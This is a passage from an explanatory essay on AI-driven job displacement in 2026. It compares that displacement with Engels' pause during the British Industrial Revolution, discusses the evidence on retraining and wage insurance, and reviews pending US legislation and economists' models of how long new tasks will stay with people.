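| California: layoff notices must disclose AI as a cause | Signed; starts July 2027 |
| New York: yearly reports on AI and hiring | Passed both houses in June; unsigned in late August |
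| Federal reporting of AI layoffs (Warner and Hawley) | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and the House in June 2026 |
| Tax on AI companies to fund training (Kelly) | Introduced September 2026 |
| Longer and wider unemployment benefits (Wyden) | Introduced October 2026 |

Wyden's bill would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). AI could cause heavy job losses without pushing unemployment that high. If half of the 6.1 million workers whom Manning and Aguirre consider most vulnerable lost their jobs, unemployment would rise by about two points, from roughly 4 percent to 6. Three million clerks and secretaries would then be looking for work at once, with only the ordinary 26 weeks of benefits.

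### AI and jobs in the 2026 elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. In "The 2026 Midterms and AI" (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses from AI.

Most voters were more concerned about other issues than about AI. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy. Their main economic worries were petrol and groceries. According to "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" in the newsletter Transformer (November 2026), AI decided few contests beyond some local races and ballot measures.

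Bills that have not passed by early January lapse and must be reintroduced. Their chances look better in the new Congress, but they would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Handloom weavers lived close together and could fill a field in Manchester, but hardly any of them could vote. Nearly all vulnerable clerical workers can vote, which gives them a kind of influence the weavers lacked. However, they are spread thinly across the country, so few politicians will win or lose a seat because of them alone.

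### Whether retraining and wage insurance work

Retraining is the remedy politicians mention most, but the evidence for it is mixed. The best American data on displaced workers come from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost jobs to foreign competition. Some officials approved applications more readily than others, so admission depended partly on luck. The economist Benjamin Hyman used this variation in a 2018 study and found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years than similar workers who were denied. Their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period.

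Ordinary job centres do less well. A federal trial in the 2010s randomly assigned about 34,000 jobseekers to different sets of services. Staff help with finding work raised earnings, but adding access to funded training made no clear difference within two and a half years.

Programmes that train people for particular jobs with local employers have much better results. Katz, Roth, Hendra and Schaberg reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and reported earnings gains of 14 to 39 percent in the year after training. The programmes screened their applicants, most of whom were fairly young and on low incomes. A 58-year-old secretary would probably gain less. The approach also depends on picking occupations that AI will not reach soon.

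Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job at lower pay. The trade programme offered it to people aged 50 and over who earned less than $50,000 in the new job. It covered half the loss, up to $10,000 over two years. A secretary whose pay fell from $48,000 to $38,000 a year would get $5,000 a year and reach the limit after two years.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared workers just old enough for this version with workers slightly too young. Eligible workers went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, mostly because they spent less time unemployed. The researchers calculated that the scheme paid for itself through extra taxes and lower benefits. An older Canadian trial with a more generous supplement had a smaller and shorter-lived effect on employment, so the result may depend on the scheme's details or on the state of the job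 market.

The American wage insurance scheme stopped taking new applicants in 2022. It would suit many people now losing office work, since their next job often pays less. But it was always small, and nobody knows whether it would still pay for itself if hundreds of thousands of clerks were competing for the same jobs, because the workers it helped back to work sooner might then take jobs from the others.

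Wage insurance would pay nothing to young people who were never hired, because they have no previous wage to insure. Paid work that leads to a qualification, as in Senator Mark Kelly's bill, comes closer to replacing what they have lost. Trials of programmes for particular jobs suggest that this approach can work, as long as employers are still hiring beginners when participants finish.

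## Why general gains arrived late

After machines took over spinning, British workers as a group waited much longer to share in the country's growth than the two years for which the American wage insurance scheme paid a displaced worker. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent, but the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

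These figures come from Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009). He named the pause after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book on the English working class described industrialists growing rich at workers' expense. Allen's yearly growth rates show when the gap opened.

| Period | Output per worker, % a year | Real wage, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
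| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

Before 1800, wages kept up with output because the new machines were confined to a few industries. But most cotton hand spinners had already lost their work by then, so national averages can look healthy while a large group of workers loses its livelihood.

### Profits and investment

Allen explains the pause by a shortage of capital. New machines required mills, and the mills' workers needed houses, streets and water. Employers could not easily use more labour in place of capital. He estimates that if capital had become 10 percent more expensive relative to labour, they would have cut the capital used per worker by only about 2 percent. Better technology therefore made capital scarcer, and the return on it rose from about 10 percent a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth.

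Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so the money for investment had to come from the rich. Allen estimates that capitalists saved 19.6 percent of their income and landowners 13.8 percent. Based on his figures for each group's share of national income, their combined savings were about 7.5 percent of national income in 1780 and 9.7 percent in 1850. Profits had to rise before investment could, and wages stagnated in the meantime. By the middle of the nineteenth century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to grow with output.

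He tested this with a model of the economy fitted to how income was divided in 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the timing of the changes in between. When he removed technical progress, nothing grew and inequality did not change. When he removed population growth, wages kept up with output, since the country no longer had to house and equip so many extra people. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising quickly, so population growth alone cannot explain the pause.

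Other historians blame poor harvests, the Napoleonic Wars, and the Corn Laws, which kept imported grain expensive until 1846. Allen thinks these were incidental because his model works without them. But that doesn't rule them out, because the wars and the Corn Laws fell in the same decades as the capital shortage, and either could have held wages down.

### Disagreements over the wage figures

The size of the pause depends on whose wage series one uses. Crafts (2020) compares four in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*.

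| Wage series | Rise in real pay, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen, using Feinstein's money wages and his own price index | 18% |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Crafts also found that Allen's own method gives a 39 percent rise in output per worker, not 46 percent. The gap between this rise and wage growth is still large with Feinstein's wage series, but it almost disappears with Humphries and Weisdorf's.

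Clark thinks workers gained more than anyone else from the Industrial Revolution. He uses a different price index and also finds that national income grew more slowly. Allen replies that Clark's index is better than Feinstein's in some respects and worse in others, and that it also shows a pause. He also objects to Clark's income figures, which rely on rents for newly let property. During inflation, new rents rise before old ones, so Clark probably overstated incomes around 1801 and understated growth afterwards.

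Most series estimate annual income by multiplying a day's wage by a guess at how many days people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf's *Unreal wages?* instead uses payments to workers hired by the year, and concludes that the older method understates incomes during the Industrial Revolution. But men with yearly contracts had unusually steady work. The study also attributes growth to an "Industrious Revolution", in which people worked more, so higher incomes did not necessarily mean higher pay per day.

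Crafts's own challenge concerns prices. Suppose a mill hand doubles the cloth she makes in a day and the price of cloth halves. Her employer receives the same money and can pay her the same wage. Her pay has doubled if measured in cloth but is unchanged if measured in bread and rent. Crafts calculated pay both ways, using Allen's wage data and newer estimates of output.

| 1770 = 100 | Output per worker | Pay, in what workers bought | Pay, in what Britain produced |
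|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 | 124 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 165 |

The measure in the last column determines how employers and workers divided the proceeds, and by 1830 it had caught up with output. On this measure, labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 59.2 percent in 1840, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 49 percent. Profits still gained a great deal, but at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 21.8 percent in 1770 to 8.5 percent in 1860. Allen's later estimates, based on tables of social classes compiled at the time, also show no overall fall in labour's share, which was the same in 1798 and 1846.

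Crafts concludes that pay rose so slowly mainly because there was little growth to share. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4 percent of workers even in 1851. Steam power added about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after Watt's patent. The population was also growing about three times as fast as before 1770. Earlier experience suggested that this would cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820, so a rise of 12 percent was a good result.

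### Families without a male wage

All these series measure the average earnings of men or manual workers, but a family's income depended on more than the father's pay. *Old questions, new data, and alternative perspectives*, a study of the accounts of 1,350 married couples, found that family incomes grew less than men's earnings during the Industrial Revolution, as one would expect if wives and daughters were losing work such as spinning.

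*Beyond the male breadwinner* (Horrell, Humphries and Weisdorf, 2022) calculates what rural labouring families of different kinds could afford by combining wages for men, women and children with parish records of 9,387 unskilled families. One couple in the records, Hannah and John North of Hampshire, married in 1804 and had seven children. The family's food needs peaked at those of 5.4 adults.

Small families with a working father lived decently and increasingly well from about 1700. Large families struggled until about 1830, and so did most families whose father had died, left or could not earn. Horrell and colleagues estimate that about a third of working families lacked a father's full support at some point. These families relied on their children's work and poor relief.

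The calculation assumes that a wife without a husband's income could work full time. Regular work for women was scarce in many parishes by 1834, so many widows must have been worse off than the study suggests. The study also uses the relatively high wage figures for men from "Unreal wages?", so its findings about struggling families do not depend on low estimates of men's pay.

Living standards grew slowly. On the wage series Crafts uses, average pay bought only 14 percent more in 1830 than in 1770, and the neediest families gained the least. The claim that profits grew at workers' expense is much less well established and now looks doubtful.

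### Who gained early

Mill owners did well, but competition limited their profits. Allen cites estimates from business records that cotton firms earned 9 to 13 percent a year on their capital, after allowing for wear and tear, in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. That was well above the rate of interest, but not enough to make the average owner rich. Weavers gained from cheap yarn for a few decades.

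Much of the benefit went to people who bought cloth, many of them abroad, since Britain exported a great deal of its cotton. Crafts cites an index of what British exports could buy in return, which fell from 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840. The same goods therefore bought about 44 percent fewer imports. Labourers spent much more on food than on clothes, so cheap cotton did little for a family that had lost a spinner's wage.

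### Learning to organise a mill

Machines alone did not make a mill productive. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) examines French cotton spinning using surveys of individual mills from 1806 and the 1840s. Spinners had previously worked at home, so the first mill owners had no established model for laying out a building or managing workers.

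The average mill's productivity rose by 82 percent after the industry had already adopted the machines. In 1806 some mills were far more productive than others. By 1840 most of the least productive had closed rather than improved, and newer, better-run mills had taken their place. Early owners seem to have chosen the number of floors and the shape of the building almost at random, while later owners settled on similar designs. In 1806 mills near a productive neighbour also tended to be more productive, probably because owners copied what worked.

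The 82 percent productivity gain in cotton proves little by itself, since productivity in French metalworking rose by 68 percent over the same period, and metalworkers had been working in plants for centuries. The pattern of change is better evidence. In metalworking and papermaking, good and bad plants improved together, whereas in cotton the gain came mostly from the disappearance of the worst mills. This suggests that part of the delay was due to trial and error, and that owners who guessed wrong lost their businesses. Their workers presumably had to find work elsewhere.

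### Skills that another mill would pay for

Even in a well-run mill, a worker gained little from becoming good at the job unless other employers wanted her too. The economist James Bessen has studied this in the power-loom mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, where firms raised each weaver's load from two looms to three in 1842. The firms had mostly hired literate young women from New England farms, who learned quickly but soon left. After 1842 they hired more local residents, including illiterate Irish immigrants. These weavers learned more slowly but stayed longer, so the mills had time to recover the cost of training them.

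Bessen argues in a 2015 book that weavers' pay rose strongly only later in the century. By then, mills used similar enough machines and methods that a weaver could take her skill to a rival, so owners had to pay experienced workers more to keep them. In his account, a new technology can require a great deal of skill for decades before workers are paid well for it.

Bessen's explanation probably accounts for less of the national pause in Britain. Allen notes that literacy and schooling hardly improved during the Industrial Revolution and that pay gaps between occupations stayed about the same, which suggests that employers were not generally short of skilled people. His evidence doesn't rule out the explanation for the mills, because weavers learned to mind three looms on the job, not at school.

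### New work elsewhere

Most displaced workers never entered a mill, so their prospects depended on other parts of the economy. According to figures from Allen that Crafts reports, the number of lower-middle-class families, such as those of shopkeepers and clerks, rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, and their share of all families rose from 8.6 to 15.4 percent. They made up nearly a third of the total increase in families.

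More new work appeared during the pause than stagnant wages suggest. But this took half a century, and the class tables do not show where the families in the new jobs came from. A Suffolk spinner's grandson might have become a railway clerk, but she could not have, and few such jobs went to women.

The three delays ended at different times. Mill owners had largely settled how to build a mill by the 1840s, but many weavers did not earn higher pay for their skill until later in the century. AI could shorten one of these delays without shortening the others.

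### What AI has done for firms so far

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that 25.0 percent of American business establishments used AI in the latest Census Bureau survey, and that 28.2 percent expected to use it within six months. Current use is 2.3 points higher than firms had forecast six months earlier. More than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms use AI, but growth has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees. The Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025, so earlier figures are not directly comparable.

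Profits have been slower to respond. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026, found that 37 percent attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier. Only about 6 percent credited it with at least 5 percent of profit and called its effect significant. Yet 80 percent of those who used AI in their own work said it had made them more productive.

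McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and more than two-fifths of respondents to the question about their own work were top executives, so the 80 percent figure is weak evidence about clerks. Company reports show a similar pattern, though. Fortune (2026) reported in March that 70 percent of S&P 500 management teams had discussed AI on their quarterly calls, while 10 percent had quantified its effect on a particular use and 1 percent had quantified its effect on earnings. Economists at Goldman Sachs found no effect on the economy as a whole, but they found gains of around 30 percent in a couple of areas where firms had properly integrated AI and measured the results.

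An hour saved by AI may not raise a firm's profit. An accountant may spend it checking her work more carefully, which helps the client. A law firm that bills by the hour may lose income. If every firm in a trade saves the same hour, competition pushes prices down and customers benefit, as buyers of cotton cloth did. Profits can therefore stay flat even when the gains are real, though they would also stay flat if the gains were small.

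AI's largest measurable effect on jobs may be in construction. Goldman estimates that construction connected with data centres employs 319,000 more people than the normal trend since 2022 would have produced. Companies announced 208,000 layoffs that they blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Lichtenberg warns against subtracting one figure from the other, because the layoff count leaves out hiring freezes and the construction work ends when the data centre is finished. The construction jobs also go mostly to electricians and builders, whereas Goldman thinks AI is reducing the employment of marketing and customer service staff.

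AI spending resembles the first stage of Allen's account, in which a new technology needs a lot of capital before it raises wages much. Companies worldwide are putting over $1 trillion into AI in 2026, and American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1 percent of national income. British industry had to wait for its own profits to pay for investment, but AI companies can raise money from savers all over the world, so the capital shortage should be shorter, if there is one at all.

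### Investment that the statistics miss

When a business reorganises, its staff spend hours redesigning procedures, cleaning up data or learning a new system. Productivity statistics include those hours but not what they produce, because the firm doesn't sell it. Productivity therefore looks too low while the firm is investing and too high afterwards, when it uses what it has already built. Erik Brynjolfsson, who leads the payroll study of young workers, set out this argument with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson in a 2021 article, and they call the pattern the productivity J-curve.

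The numbers below are invented. The firm has 100 workers throughout.

| Stage | Workers making the product | Workers reorganising | Output each producing worker makes | Total output | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Reorganising | 92 | 8 | 1.05 | 96.6 | 0.97 |
| Afterwards | 100 | 0 | 1.15 | 115 | 1.15 |

In the middle stage, AI makes each producing worker 5 percent more productive, but the firm's measured productivity falls by about 3 percent. Measured productivity then jumps by 19 percent, which overstates the real improvement that year. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson calculated that counting the hidden investment that accompanied earlier computers and software would raise the level of American productivity in 2017 by about 16 percent.

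Some of the evidence for 2026 fits. The 6 percent of high performers in McKinsey's survey stood out partly because they redesigned how work was done, while other companies added AI to their existing routines. French cotton is also a good precedent, because productivity there took off well after the machines arrived. Still, the argument is hard to test while the investment is going on, because disappointing figures look the same whether firms are building something valuable or wasting their money. The high performers might also have redesigned work because they could afford to, in which case the redesign doesn't explain their success. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said the cost of running AI was already limiting their use of it, which is a simpler explanation for some of the missing profit.

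### A shorter wait or less time to adjust

Power looms wove a tenth of Britain's cotton cloth eighteen years after the first profitable one, whereas a quarter of American businesses were using AI four years after ChatGPT appeared. The comparison exaggerates how much faster AI spread, because a business counts as a user if it uses AI for anything at all, but AI did spread faster.

Faster adoption should shorten the time firms need to learn. A French mill owner who chose the wrong building was stuck with it, whereas a company can drop a bad AI system in months and copy a better one from a competitor. But if AI follows the pattern of the French mills, much of the gain will come from new firms replacing old ones. An office worker whose employer adapts may get a new role, but one whose employer closes has to find another job, possibly with a rival that needs half as many staff.

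Displacement may also happen less evenly than adoption. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. If one worker in eleven, or about 9 percent, were displaced evenly over ten years, that would be less than 1 percent of workers a year, and retirements could cover much of it. If half of the displacement came in a two-year recession, it would be more than 2 percent a year, when other employers were also cutting back. Something similar happened to the handloom weavers, whose pay never properly recovered after the slump of 1826.

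Announced layoffs have swung widely in 2026. Lichtenberg reports a record 38,579 cuts blamed on AI in May, about 40 percent of that month's total, and 1,265 in October. Managers expect more cuts than they make. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent expected AI to shrink their workforce over the following year, about twice the share who now say it did. This year 39 percent expect it to. If these expectations are also premature, workers will have a little more time to adjust.

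### Whether people will keep the new tasks

The longest of the three delays ended because new work appeared that machines could not do. David Autor, an economist at MIT, and his colleagues found that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Autor argues that people are bad at imagining future jobs, so a forecast that counts only the jobs at risk will always look too gloomy.

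The same research is less comforting for clerks. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. The researchers also found that automation has reduced demand for labour faster over the past forty years than before, while the technologies that create new work have not sped up to match.

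Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks this pattern could end. In a 2024 paper, he and Donghyun Suh rank all the tasks people do by complexity and assume that machines gradually take them over, starting with the simplest. A weaver's daughter who became a bookkeeper was safe from the power loom because it could not keep books. An AI system that can learn any task a person can learn could do her new job too. If there is a limit to the complexity of what people can do, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. If there is no limit, or if the number of tasks falls slowly enough as complexity rises, people always have work left to do and wages may rise indefinitely.

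Wages need not fall steadily as automation advances. While some essential tasks still need people, those who do them limit output and can become very well paid. But wages can also drop well before machines do everything, if automation frees workers faster than companies build equipment for them to use. Allen explains Engels' pause in a similar way, with wages stagnating until capital caught up. In his model, though, people are always needed to work with the capital, while in Korinek and Suh's worst case they are not.

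Autor replies in part that AI need not be used this way. He argues that it could let people with less training do work now reserved for experts, as nurse practitioners already do some of what doctors used to do. That would create good jobs for people without elite degrees. It would also make expertise less scarce, which might lower experts' pay. The arrangement works only as long as the AI needs a person to use it.

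Other economists argue that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything, because computing power is limited and companies would use it where it was worth most. This is a sound argument that jobs would remain, but it doesn't show that they would pay well. If a program can do an hour of bookkeeping for $2, no employer will pay a person much more than that for the same work. A stronger argument is that people sometimes want a human to do the job, for instance as a nurse, teacher or judge. Nobody knows how many jobs that preference would support once AI was much cheaper.

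The past cannot settle this, since every machine in Autor's data could do only what its makers had designed it for. Korinek's worry can matter even if AI does not learn every task, because the effect depends on how long people keep a new task before a machine learns it. Suppose that new tasks equal to 1 percent of all work appear each year. They will make up 40 percent of all work if people keep each one for forty years, but 5 percent if people keep each one for five years, even though new work appears just as fast.

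A few kinds of office work already look short-lived. In 2023 companies advertised well-paid jobs for "prompt engineers", who wrote careful instructions for chatbots. By 2025 the Wall Street Journal described the job as obsolete because newer models needed less help. AI agents have since become far better at completing whole freelance projects. Physical jobs such as wiring a building are likely to last much longer.

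If new tasks were soon automated, the process Bessen describes would also fail. Lowell's weavers eventually earned more because their skill stayed useful long enough for other mill owners to want it. If people will do a new kind of work for only five years, a clerk who spends two of them training has three left to earn back the cost, and her employer has little reason to share it.
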